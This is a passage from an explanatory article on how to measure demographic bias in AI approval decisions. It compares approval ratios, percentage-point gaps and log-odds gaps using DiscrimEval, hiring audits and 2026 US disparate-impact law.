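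Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the city replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a category that scores above the median for the whole sample. This fixes the baseline, since about half of all applicants score above the median. Two scoring tools are therefore compared at the same overall rate even if one employer interviews most applicants and the other very few. This is an advantage over ratios calculated at each employer's own selection rate.

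The published ratio may not describe the decisions people face. If two groups of equal size have a log-odds gap of 0.5 at every cutoff, selecting everyone above the median gives rates of 43.8% and 56.2%, a ratio of 0.78. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the rates are about 7.8% and 12.2%, and the ratio falls to 0.64 (our calculation).

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who have carried out audits under the law, warn in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that auditors lack standard procedures, so audit quality may vary. The baseline is less of a problem here because the city requires employers to publish the selection or scoring rates alongside the ratios. Readers can use these rates to calculate the percentage-point and log-odds gaps between two groups.

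### The federal position in 2026

The four-fifths rule is part of *disparate impact* law, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others. The Supreme Court interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act to include this kind of liability in 1971, and Congress added it to the statute in 1991. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements apply to selection tools that use AI.

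A 2025 executive order has since led both the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the doctrine, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a legal opinion dated June 9, calls the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes regardless of the employer's likely intent. Its main objection is that employers will make decisions based on race to keep outcomes equal.

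Under the opinion's reading of Title VII, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that this practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well with less impact. Statistics can still be evidence of intentional discrimination, but a low ratio on its own would rarely be enough.

The same opinion describes the Guidelines as "still in effect today", but the federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has reached the White House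 for review. Rescission would not repeal the statute. According to the National Law Review, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and some states and cities are adding their own requirements.

The four-fifths rule is a poor fit for a yes/no test with matched applications. The agencies wrote the rule for real applicants, who differ in their qualifications, and its 20% tolerance leaves room for those differences. In the mortgage experiment, the two copies differed only in the stated race. Title VII separately forbids employers to treat a person worse "because of" race, which the Justice Department interprets as meaning that the outcome would have been different had the person's race been different. A matched test measures whether changing the stated race changes the outcome. If a hiring model produced the same pattern as GPT-4 Turbo did with mortgages,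 its approval ratio of 0.91 would clear the four-fifths threshold, but this would be no defense against a claim that it had rejected some applicants because they were Black.

### When a ratio is the right measure

The approval ratio can be the most natural way to describe an applicant's disadvantage. Someone whose chance of getting a job falls from 10% to 5% would have to apply for twice as many jobs to expect the same number of offers. A fall from 95% to 90% is also 5 percentage points, but the applicant would hardly notice a difference in approvals. It would still double their risk of denial, from 5% to 10%, so the ratio of denials may be more relevant where most people expect approval, as with routine insurance claims.

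The approval ratio also determines each group's share of the people selected. If equal numbers of two groups apply and the ratio is r, the less-approved group makes up r/(1 + r) of those selected. At a ratio of 0.5, that group makes up one-third of the successful applicants, whether the employer accepts 2% of people or 60%. This makes the ratio useful for scarce goods such as jobs, scholarships and research grants, where a fixed number of places is shared among applicants.

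Some kinds of discrimination would keep the approval ratio constant. If a model rejects a random fifth of one group's applications and judges the rest as it judges everyone else's, the approval ratio is 0.80 at every baseline. But the log-odds gap is 0.25 when the reference group's approval rate is 10% and 1.25 when it is 90% (our calculation). Anyone who assumed a constant log-odds shift would wrongly conclude that the model discriminated more when judging strong applications.

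## The log-odds gap and the DiscrimEval questions

Tamkin and colleagues introduced the log-odds gap to tests of language models in a study that Anthropic published in December 2023. Researchers still use the study's 70 decision questions, known as DiscrimEval, but they have scored them in several other ways. The choice of scoring method can change which of two models looks more biased.

### How the researchers built the questions

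Tamkin and colleagues wanted to cover decisions that people might use a language model to make, including uses nobody had tried yet. They used a language model to generate 96 topics, each involving a decision to accept or reject a person. For each topic, the model wrote a short case with blanks for age, race and gender, ending in a yes/no question where "yes" was supposed to be the good outcome for the person. The researchers read all 96 cases and kept 70. They dropped cases about children, for instance, because they would have had to fill the age blank with adult ages such as 90.

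The 70 questions range from decisions about mortgages, parole and organ transplants to whether to go on a date. In one, the model must decide whether a firm should offer a job to an accountant who has glowing references but little experience and would need a lot of training.

The researchers filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100 in steps of ten), three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five races (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American). That makes 135 profiles for each question and 9,450 prompts in all. In a second version, a name suggested the person's race and gender instead.

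The instructions for writing the cases specified an answer that "leans towards 'yes'", with some factors against it. This made high baseline approval rates likely, which is a problem when scoring these questions in percentage points.

### A regression on log-odds

The researchers converted each prompt's approval probability to log-odds. They then fitted a *mixed-effects linear regression*, which splits the log-odds into fixed and random effects.

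*Fixed effects* are averages over all the questions, such as how much the log-odds change when the person is Black instead of white. *Random effects* are each question's departures from those averages. Some questions have a higher baseline than others, since a model may approve refunds more readily than parole. The demographic effect can also vary, so that being Black might add 0.8 to the log-odds for a visa but only 0.2 for a loan. The regression treats these departures as draws from a common distribution. In symbols, it is

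y = Xβ + Zu + ε

where y is the log-odds for each prompt, β the fixed effects, u the random effects and ε whatever is left over. X and Z record which profile and which question each prompt contained.

The coefficient for a demographic group is its *discrimination score*. A positive score means that the model favored the group over the reference profile, a white 60-year-old man, and a negative score means the opposite. Age is a single numeric variable measured in standard deviations, so its coefficient is the change for an age difference of about 26 years (our calculation). The reference age is 60 because that is the average of the nine ages.

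Tamkin and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which gave very similar estimates. For each question, they subtracted the reference profile's log-odds from the other group's, then averaged the results. The discrimination score is therefore close to an unweighted average of 70 log-odds gaps, one for each question.

The DiscrimEval paper notes that a score of +1.0 would raise an approval probability of 50% to 73%. By our calculation, the same score would raise 95% only to 98.1% and 99% only to 99.6%.

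The researchers considered using the raw probability of "yes", which is easier to understand, but chose log-odds for reasons they give in a footnote. Raw probabilities are subject to the ceiling and floor effects covered earlier. Using them would also have meant filtering out the questions that a model nearly always approves or rejects, which differ from model to model. With log-odds, the researchers could keep all 70 questions. They also note that log-odds follow a normal distribution more closely, which suits a linear regression.

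### What Claude 2.0 did

The results are dated, since Claude 2.0 is a 2023 model. It favored women and non-binary people over men, favored all four non-white groups over white people, and disfavored people over 60. The direction of these gaps was mostly the same across questions.

The gaps were smaller when a name replaced the explicit label, and the gap for Black-associated names was not statistically significant. That may be partly because the names were ambiguous, since human raters identified the race correctly for only 58% of the Black-associated names. Emotional wording made the gaps larger, and a formal bulleted list made them smaller. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, or asking the model to ignore demographics, reduced the average score to about 0.15, while the answers still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92.

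### Problems in the questions themselves

Christian and Mazor (2026) report in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that five of the 70 questions are unusable. In two of them, "yes" is the bad outcome. One asks whether a telemarketing company should block a caller's future calls, and the other asks whether to suspend someone's account. A third gives the therapist's gender but the patient's race. Tamkin and colleagues had asked human raters to check that "yes" was the better outcome, but the raters saw only 29 of the 70 questions.

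A more widespread problem is that a language model also filled in the blanks and changed other words while smoothing the grammar. Christian and Mazor removed the race from each set of five prompts that should have differed only in race, and found that the remaining texts still differed in 91% of the sets. A question about military recruitment describes 60-year-olds as "young", "old" or "elderly" depending on their race and gender. A log-odds gap on these prompts can include the effect of such words. Yang and colleagues ran the questions on two Llama models and found no demographic gap that clearly exceeded the effect of a harmless rewording.

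These flaws affect every score based on the original prompts, whether it is in log-odds or percentage points. Christian and Mazor avoided them by writing one fixed template per question, in which only the demographic words and the grammar that depends on them can change.

### Scoring the questions in percentage points

*The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether compressing a language model to make it run faster changes its biases. It uses raw probabilities rather than log-odds. The score is the highest probability of "yes" among the 135 profiles minus the lowest, averaged over all 70 questions. It ranges from 0, if the profile never matters, to 1, if on every question one profile is certain to get a yes and another is certain to get a no.

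A saturated question adds almost nothing to this score but still counts as one of the 70. If every profile has an approval probability between 99.9% and 99.99%, the question contributes at most 0.0009, whatever the log-odds gaps are. A model's score can therefore fall just because its approval probabilities move closer to 0% or 100%.

That makes some of the results hard to interpret. The Llama 2 model scored 0.22 before compression. Storing its weights at lower precision raised the score to 0.49, while deleting half of them in a regular pattern cut it to 0.03. The model with deleted weights may have responded less to demographics, or it may have given much the same answer to everyone. Kirsten and colleagues found that this kind of deletion could make models ignore instructions or write nonsense, which gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. The average probability of "yes" before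 and after compression would help show which explanation is right. The published formula also uses the plain probability of "yes", without dividing by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so a damaged model that starts its answer with some other word would score lower too.

Another drawback of taking the highest and lowest of 135 values is that random variation increases the score. Suppose demographics have no effect, but accidental differences in wording make the probabilities vary between profiles with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The expected difference between the highest and lowest is then about 10 points (our calculation, assuming independent and normally distributed variation), which is about the same as the Mistral model's score of 0.10 before compression. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar formula but averages the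 probability within each subgroup before subtracting, which should remove some of this noise.

*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025), a collection of 14 tests for gender bias, includes a test called *DiscriminationTamkin* that uses the DiscrimEval questions. The models answered at temperature 1. Pikuliak calculated each gender's share of yes answers across all the questions, then took the largest difference between any two of the three genders. The documentation lists 2,084 prompts for this test, after some of the original prompts were removed because of noisy wording. Across 12 models, the differences ranged from 0.01, for GPT-4o and three others, to 0.08, for a small Llama 3.1 model.

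Because this method pools the questions before comparing genders, opposite gaps cancel. If a model favors women by 10 points on one question and men by 10 points on another, its GenderBench score for the two is 0, while the method of Kirsten and colleagues would give 0.10. Both results are correct, but GenderBench measures whether a gender comes out ahead overall, while the other method measures how much the profile matters to individual decisions.

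A GenderBench score also needs to be read with the baseline approval rate. A difference of 0.01 is a log-odds gap of 0.04 when the approval rates are 50% and 51%, but 0.23 when they are 95% and 96%. The software records the success rate for each gender, so anyone who runs the test can look up the baseline.

### Leaving out the near-certain answers

Another option is to leave out the questions that a model almost always approves or rejects. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, adapted the 70 questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. They varied age, gender and background (European-American, African-American, Mexican, Dutch, Moroccan or Turkish). Like Claude 2.0, both models generally favored women, younger people and Black people when the prompt stated these details.

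GPT-4o's average probability of "yes" in English was 83%, and many questions drew a near-certain yes or no. Huijzer and Chen therefore published one set of averages for all 70 questions and another for only the questions whose average probability was between 5% and 95%. The table shows the gap between the most and least favored backgrounds when the prompt stated the background. We calculated the log-odds gaps from the coefficients of their regression, which used all 70 questions.

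| Model and language | Gap, all 70 questions | Questions left after filtering | Gap after filtering | Log-odds gap, all 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, English | 4.4 points | 29 | 9.6 points | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, English | 2.6 points | 18 | 10.2 points | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5, Dutch | 5.6 points | 19 | 16.3 points | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, Dutch | 3.7 points | 10 | 19.5 points | 0.41 |

In English, GPT-3.5 looks clearly more biased than GPT-4o over all 70 questions. After filtering, GPT-4o looks slightly more biased, and it also has the larger gap in log-odds. Filtering reverses the order in Dutch as well, but there GPT-3.5 has the larger gap in log-odds, as it does in the unfiltered percentages. Filtering and log-odds can therefore rank the same two models differently, even though both deal with saturation.

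Much of the increase after filtering occurs because the excluded questions had little or no gap and pulled down the average. If they had no gap at all, removing them would multiply the average gap by 70 divided by the number of questions left. By our calculation, this would give English gaps of 10.6 points for GPT-3.5 and 10.2 for GPT-4o, close to the published 9.6 and 10.2. In Dutch it would give 20.5 and 25.9, well above the published figures, so the excluded questions must have had gaps averaging between 1 and 2 points.

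The filter also changes which questions the comparison covers. In English, 29 questions remain for GPT-3.5 and 18 for GPT-4o, so at least 11 count only for GPT-3.5. This matters because the gaps differed by subject. Averaged over models, languages and prompt types, the gap between backgrounds was 3.1 points for the full set, 5.3 for finance and 5.9 for personal and educational decisions. If more finance questions survive the filter for one model than for another, the first can look more biased even if both have the same gap on every question. Tamkin and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they noted that average approval rates are specific to each model.

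Huijzer and Chen's filter also tends to retain the questions with the largest gaps, because it uses the average over all profiles, which already includes the demographic effect. If a model approved everyone of one background and rejected everyone of another, the average would fall in the middle and the question would stay. A question on which demographics made no difference would stay only if the case itself was close.

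Researchers could reduce both problems by choosing one set of questions for all the models, based on the approval rate for the reference profile. This common set might be very small, though, because as few as 10 questions are left for one of the models.

### Large shifts that change almost no decisions

Averaging the gap in log-odds includes every question and gives each one the same weight, however certain the answer. But very small changes in probability can then dominate the average. If the approval probability falls from 99.99% to 99.9%, the log-odds fall by 2.3, although the probability falls by only 0.09 percentage points. A model that always gives its most probable answer would approve the applicant both times.

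If a model shows this 2.3 shift on ten of the 70 questions and no shift on the other 60, its average log-odds gap is 0.33. A second model would have the same average with a shift of 0.33 on every question, each from a baseline of 50%. The second model's approval rate would fall by about 8 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.013 points for the first (our calculation). Their discrimination scores would be equal, although the second model would turn down hundreds of times as many additional people. The random effects in a mixed-effects regression would show that the first model's shifts come from a few questions, but the headline score is still the average.

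Christian and Mazor ran 65 of the questions with two genders and four races, and compared each answer with the answer to a version that mentioned neither gender nor race. The average absolute difference in log-odds was 1.34 for a small Qwen model and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A fall of 3.85 would lower an approval rate of 50% to 2%, but would lower a rate of 99.99% only to 99.5%. The average alone is not enough to tell which is closer to what happened. It also combines shifts in both directions, so it does not measure favoritism towards any group.

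The reply to this objection is that a shift too small to change the decision in an easy case could change it in a closer one. The researchers asked for DiscrimEval cases that lean towards approval, but a real lender or employer would also see weaker applicants. If the same fall of 2.3 in log-odds applied at a baseline of 50%, the approval rate would drop to 9%. Even at a baseline of 99.99%, the fall means 10 denials in 10,000 instead of 1, which could matter for a decision as serious as an organ transplant.

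Some evidence suggests that a model's probabilities can show a preference that its answers don't. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested models that return a choice with probabilities attached instead of writing text. On benchmark questions about people that didn't give enough information to answer, a commercial model called Jev declined to pick anyone 99.5% of the time, but the probability it gave to the other answers leaned towards the stereotype. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite a study in which removing the option to abstain turned abstentions into confident stereotyped answers. That study supports the reply only in part, because it changed the available answers rather than the strength of a case.

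The reply depends on the shift staying about the same as the case gets weaker. A measurement at 99.99% is poor evidence of that, partly because log-odds are hard to measure there. If words other than "yes" and "no" take up 1% of the probability, this hardly matters at ordinary approval rates. But when "no" has a probability of only 0.01%, that 1% is a hundred times as large, and some of it may belong to other ways of refusing. Christian and Mazor added up the probabilities of variants in capitalization and spacing for this reason.

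They also had trouble with the service that ran GPT-4.1. It reported only the 20 most probable tokens, so when "yes" or "no" was missing from the list, they used the probability of the 20th token as an upper limit. The reported probabilities also varied substantially between identical requests at temperature 0, so they averaged 50 requests. Jev has a simpler problem because it rounds probabilities to two decimals. An answer of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, but 1.00 has no finite log-odds.

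Yang and colleagues recommend measures that use the probabilities directly, such as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It detects shifts that change no answers but gives them little weight near certainty. By our calculation, the fall from 99.99% to 99.9% has a divergence of 0.0007, while the same log-odds shift starting from 50% has a divergence of 0.55, about 800 times as much. The divergence has no sign, so it cannot show which group the model favored, and it too depends on the baseline.

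A rougher method is to cap the probabilities at 1% and 99% before converting them to log-odds. A fall from 99.99% to 99.9% then counts as zero, and all 70 questions stay in the comparison for every model. But the cap brings back a mild ceiling effect. For example, a rise from 97% to 99.5% counts as 1.1 in log-odds instead of 1.8. If the average gap drops sharply after capping, most of it came from probabilities below 1% or above 99%.

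## What happens when decisions are averaged or sampled

A baseline approval rate can describe one prompt or a whole set of applicants. The *single-prompt baseline* is the probability that a model answers yes to one application with the reference profile. The *population baseline* is the share of yes answers over many such applications. A population baseline of 50% can come from a model that gives every applicant close to a 50% chance of approval, or from one that almost always approves half of them and almost always rejects the rest.

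Mozo Quesada and colleagues found an extreme case when they showed models 1,508 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so it identified the stereotypical sentence 100% of the time when that sentence came first and 0.5% of the time when it came second. Averaged over both orders, the rate was about 50%, which looks like indecision.

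### Averaging shrinks the log-odds gap

Suppose a model approves one application with probability 2% and another with probability 98%, and changing the applicant's race raises the log-odds of both by 1.0. The first probability rises to 5.3% and the second to 99.3%, so the average rises from 50% to 52.3%. The log-odds of those averages are 0 and 0.09, so the gap calculated from them is only 0.09, although the shift was 1.0 on each application.

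The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of applications. Every pair has a population baseline of 50% and a shift of 1.0 (our calculation).

| Single-prompt baselines | Average after the shift | Percentage-point gap | Log-odds gap from the averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.00 |
| 25% and 75% | 68.3% | 18.3 | 0.77 |
| 10% and 90% | 59.6% | 9.6 | 0.39 |
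| 2% and 98% | 52.3% | 2.3 | 0.09 |

The percentage-point gap varies tenfold, so the population baseline alone can't tell us how large a gap to expect.

Statisticians call the problem in the last column *non-collapsibility*. Colnet and colleagues define a measure as collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The percentage-point gap is collapsible, with every application weighted equally. In the last row, the two applications have gaps of 3.3 and 1.3 points, which average 2.3. The approval ratio is also collapsible, but applications with higher approval rates count for more. The two ratios are 0.38 and 0.99, and the ratio of the average approval rates is 0.96. The log-odds gap is not collapsible. Its pooled value is 0.09, although it is 1.0 on both applications.

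This can happen even when the groups are perfectly matched. Colnet and colleagues describe an imaginary drug trial with the same mix of men and women in both arms. Treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by 6 within each sex, but by 3.9 in the trial as a whole.

This again happens because the curve is S-shaped. The two applications are on its flat ends, but their average is 50%, where the curve is steep and a change of 2.3 percentage points corresponds to only 0.09 in log-odds.

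For a small shift d, we can estimate how much the gap shrinks. Write m for the average of the single-prompt baselines and V for their variance. The percentage-point gap is roughly d times the average of p(1 − p), which equals m(1 − m) − V. Dividing by m(1 − m), the slope of the curve at the population baseline, turns this back into log-odds:

pooled log-odds gap ≈ d × [1 − V / (m(1 − m))]

The fraction is 0 when every application has the same probability of approval and approaches 1 as the answers become certain. Larger shifts usually have no simple formula, and *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) recommends numerical integration or simulation.

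Pooling moves a constant log-odds gap towards zero but never past it, according to *Rothman diagrams* (2023). The gap shrinks a lot only when it is large to begin with and the baselines are far apart. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), a gap of 1.0 at baselines of about 18% and 62% shrinks only to 0.79 when pooled.

Researchers who have the probability for each prompt can avoid the problem by averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities. In the example with 2% and 98%, the average log-odds rise from 0 to 1.0. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) makes the same point about odds, whose ratio stays constant under a geometric mean but not under an arithmetic one. The discrimination score for the DiscrimEval questions also averages log-odds.

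### Fixed answers and borderline cases

A model that always gives its most probable answer approves an application whenever the probability of yes is above 50%. We can treat this as a cut-off on the strength of the case. Let s be the log-odds of approval that the model would assign to an application with the reference profile. Applicants with that profile get a yes if s is above 0. If another group's log-odds are higher by d, its members get a yes if s is above −d. The gap is therefore the share of applicants whose cases lie between the two cut-offs:

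gap = share of applicants with −d < s ≤ 0

For a small shift, this is about d times the density of applicants at the cut-off, so what matters is how many cases are borderline. Take three pools of 1,000 applicants and a shift of 0.5 (our calculation):

| Strength of the applicants, in log-odds | Baseline | Extra approvals | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly from −2 to +2 | 50% | 125 | 12.5 points |
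| 500 below −3, 500 above +3 | 50% | 0 | 0 points |
| 200 spread evenly from −0.5 to 0, 800 above 0 | 80% | 200 | 20 points |

The gap is largest in the pool with a baseline of 80%. With fixed answers, the gap peaks near a 50% baseline only if the applicants have a suitable distribution, such as the bell curve that personnel psychologists assume for hiring tests.

If strengths follow a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped, fixed answers give the same formula as a constant shift. But the pooled log-odds gap is then d divided by the scale of the distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads out the applicants' strengths, so the gap can be smaller or larger than the shift on each application. This weakens the earlier comparison of two models in the mortgage experiment, which ran at temperature 0. Their pooled log-odds gaps were nearly equal, but their shifts on individual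 applications may have been quite different.

The cut-off depends on the software that uses the answer and need not be 50%. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would therefore send the request to a person, even though the model's preferred answer is the same.

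Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had models score 572 CVs from 0 to 100 and labeled a candidate a fit at 50 or above. They scored each unchanged CV seven times and counted how often a label differed from that CV's usual one. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 5.6% of labels differed. When they moved the cut-off across the scale, labels changed most often where many CVs had scores close to it. The study measured random variation between runs, not a response to demographics, but a small change in score from either cause changes a decision only if the score crosses the cut-off.

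### Top answers and full probabilities

Jev and other *decision models* return probabilities instead of text, so audits of them from autumn 2026 can compare the top answers with the underlying probabilities.

*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026), the audit closest to a test of approvals, ran the 9,450 DiscrimEval prompts that state demographics explicitly on Jev and five open models. Five of the six models favored women over men by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. The largest effect on the average probability of yes was 1.5 percentage points, for Cloudflare's clef-flash. By our calculation, that model's log-odds shift of 0.097 would have added 2.4 points if every baseline had been 50%.

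Swapping a man for a woman changed 34 to 110 of 3,150 top answers (1% to 3.5%), depending on the model. Nearly all of these were borderline cases, and only one changed pair had a probability of at least 75% for the top option in both answers. Some changes went against women, so the share of changed answers is not the same as a gap. For Jev, part of that share is noise, since sending identical requests a second time changed 135 of 9,450 top answers. Havinga used the original texts, so the flaws in the DiscrimEval questions also affect these results.

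Top answers can change little even when the probabilities change a lot. Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev on a classic problem about *sunk costs*, in which people tend to keep investing in a bad project because they have already spent money on it. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses, but mentioning past spending raised the average probability of investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original problem, and from 0% to about 9% in an edited version. In another classic problem, describing outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability of the risky option by 34 percentage points, but raised the share of responses with that option as the answer by only 3.

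These tests measured cognitive biases rather than discrimination. In the study's race and gender part, Jev suggested prices for a car buyer, and the only clear racial gap was $12.30 on a scale covering $2,145. That gap isn't comparable to a difference in approval rates.

Top answers can also exaggerate a preference. Havinga asked who had written a child's phrase that gave no hint of gender. On average, clef-flash gave "girl" a 59% probability over "boy", but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named one of the two. If a model slightly favors the same answer on every question, that answer will be its top answer every time.

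Mozo Quesada and colleagues calculated a stereotype score from models' top answers and again from their probabilities. Neither method is generally more sensitive. For Jev, which nearly always declined to pick anyone, the probabilities gave a higher score in all 11 question categories. For clef-flash, they gave a lower score, by 13.8 points out of 100 in questions about disability.

Havinga recommends reading a model's output in the same way as the application that uses it. This is the right way to estimate how many people the current system treats differently. To predict the effects of a different cut-off or a weaker set of applicants, researchers also need the model's probabilities.

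### What repeated answers can reveal

For many reasoning models, token probabilities are not available. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the steps vary from run to run. Even if a service reported the probability of the final "yes", that number would apply only to the reasoning in that run. Ul Haq and colleagues could not get token probabilities for the two GPT-6 models they tested, or set the temperature to 0. Researchers who face these limits have to ask repeatedly and count the answers.

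Counting yes answers works well for measuring the percentage-point gap. A prompt with an approval probability of 99% produces 99% yes answers on average, whether researchers run it ten times or a thousand. An estimate from a few runs is noisy but not systematically too high or too low, so the errors tend to cancel over many prompts.

Log-odds are harder to estimate. If a model answers yes in all ten runs, the estimated odds are 10/0, so the log-odds are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both counts:

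estimated log-odds = ln((yes + 0.5) / (no + 0.5))

For ten yeses and no noes, adding 0.5 to each count gives log-odds of ln(10.5/0.5), or about 3.0. This value depends on how many times the researchers asked, so 100 yeses in 100 runs would give about 5.3.

Ten runs can't reliably distinguish an approval probability of 99% from one of 99.99%, because both usually produce ten approvals (90% and 99.9% of the time, respectively). Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the estimated log-odds finite but doesn't recover the difference. If these were the rates for two groups, the true log-odds gap would be 4.6, but the average estimate would be about 0.1 (our calculation). Even with 300 runs, there is a 5% chance of seeing no denials when the approval probability is 99%.

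Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a sampled version of DiscrimEval that also works for reasoning models. They collected ten answers for each question and demographic profile, grouped the 70 questions into nine topics, and calculated the share of yes answers for each topic and profile. They then measured the percentage-point difference between each profile and a white 40-year-old man, a measure that avoids non-collapsibility.

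The study tested whether models can predict their own behavior and was not a bias audit, but it gives an idea of how noisy measured gaps can be. For five of the 12 model configurations, the gaps were too unreliable to use. With 50 answers on each side, random variation was about as large as the real differences between conditions. We calculate that, at that sample size, a gap between two rates near 50% would have a standard error of up to 10 points, far more than most of the gaps in recent audits.

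Random variation can also make a biased model look fair. Ul Haq and colleagues added a line stating or suggesting the candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin to each CV, and checked whether candidates dropped out of the top five for a job. With GPT-6 Luna, between 24.5% and 50% of them did, depending on the line. But 29.6% also dropped out when the researchers scored the same CVs again without an added line. With Jev, at most 8.2% dropped out with an added line and 2.9% without one.

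Ul Haq and colleagues found statistically significant effects on Jev's scores, of up to 0.37 points out of 100, and none on the scores of the two GPT-6 models. These results don't show that Jev is more biased, because its scores varied much less between runs than GPT-6 Luna's, which makes small effects easier to detect. The models were also scored differently. Jev gave a probability for each level of a criterion, such as relevant experience, and the researchers averaged over the levels. The GPT-6 models picked a single level, so a slight change in preference could affect a score only if it changed which level they picked.

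To check whether their audit could detect a gap, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size, and their measurements tracked those sizes. This makes their finding of almost no demographic effect more convincing.

### Combining prompts in a hierarchical model

A *hierarchical logistic model* works like the mixed-effects regression that Tamkin and colleagues used, but takes yes/no answers instead of probabilities. A simple version is

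log-odds of yes on prompt i = aᵢ + dᵢ × g

where g is 0 for the reference profile and 1 for the other group. The model assumes that the baselines aᵢ and the shifts dᵢ each follow a normal distribution across prompts, and estimates the averages and spreads from all the answers together.

The estimate for each prompt combines its own answers with the pattern in the others. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends it for evaluations that repeat the same questions. Ten yeses in ten runs no longer produce an infinite log-odds estimate, because the other prompts make extremely high values unlikely. The average of the dᵢ estimates the shift on individual prompts, so it avoids the shrinkage that comes from pooling approval rates.

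However, the estimate depends on the assumed distributions, especially for prompts that get the same answer in every run. Suppose the baselines average 2 in log-odds, and one prompt gets ten yeses in ten runs. If the baselines have a standard deviation of 1, the most likely baseline for this prompt is 2.7, an approval probability of 93%. If the standard deviation is 3, it is 3.9, or 98% (our calculation). A hierarchical model estimates the standard deviation from the data, but when many prompts get only yeses, the data provide little information about how high the highest baselines are.

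Researchers who fit these models with Bayesian methods also have to choose *priors*, which state how plausible each value is before they see the data. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, uses a prior that puts about 95% of the probability on a standard deviation below 2 for the differences between test items. That may suit grammar questions, but the same prior could make the estimated differences too small for a model that approves some applications with a probability of 99.99% and others with a probability of 2%. A normal distribution would also poorly describe prompts that fall into two clusters, one of clear approvals and one of clear rejections.

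*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which tested whether language models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, fitted a hierarchical model with a separate baseline for each item but a common effect of the wording. In a discrimination test, this hierarchical model would assume that race shifts the log-odds equally on every application. Letting the shift vary helps, but applications that get a yes in every run for both groups still provide almost no information about their own shifts, so the hierarchical model estimates those shifts mainly from borderline applications. If race matters more in borderline applications than in easy ones, the estimates for the easy ones will be too large.

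*Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) explains that in medical trials, a log-odds effect for individual patients is well defined only if the statistical model is correctly specified, whereas a difference in average risk usually does not depend on this. For sampled answers, it therefore makes sense to report the plain percentage-point gap next to the hierarchical estimate, and to show how much the estimate changes under other reasonable priors.

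The choice of statistical model matters much less when the probabilities are available. Havinga fitted a hierarchical model to the log-odds from the six decision models, and its estimates of the gender gap matched simple averages over the questions to the third decimal place.

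## Experiments in which the approval rate changed

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied whether instructions against bias still work when a hiring prompt contains realistic details. The details sharply lowered approval rates, so the same models were tested at very different rates. The published tables list the rates for white and Black applicants with and without the details.

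To test whether the shift is constant, we take the log-odds gap from before the change, apply it to the new baseline and convert the result back into percentage points. If the observed gap is close to this prediction, the new baseline is enough to explain why the gap changed; otherwise, something else changed too.

### Matched résumés with and without company details

Karvonen and Marks used about 110 to 120 real résumés from information technology workers. They gave each one a name and pronouns suggesting a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

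- The *legal reminder* says briefly that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
- The *emphatic warning*, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, says that demographics must not influence the decision and rules out discrimination in either direction.
- The *assumption check* asks the model to look for hidden assumptions and to verify that any requirement the applicant lacks is really necessary.
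- The *neutrality statement* explains over three paragraphs that favoring any race, in either direction, is unfair.

In the realistic version, the prompt also named a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and included text about its culture from its careers page. Some prompts added a *selectivity instruction*, which told the model that the company receives over 200 applications and can interview only 10 people, so it should accept roughly the top 10%. The models answered with only a yes or no, or wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first.

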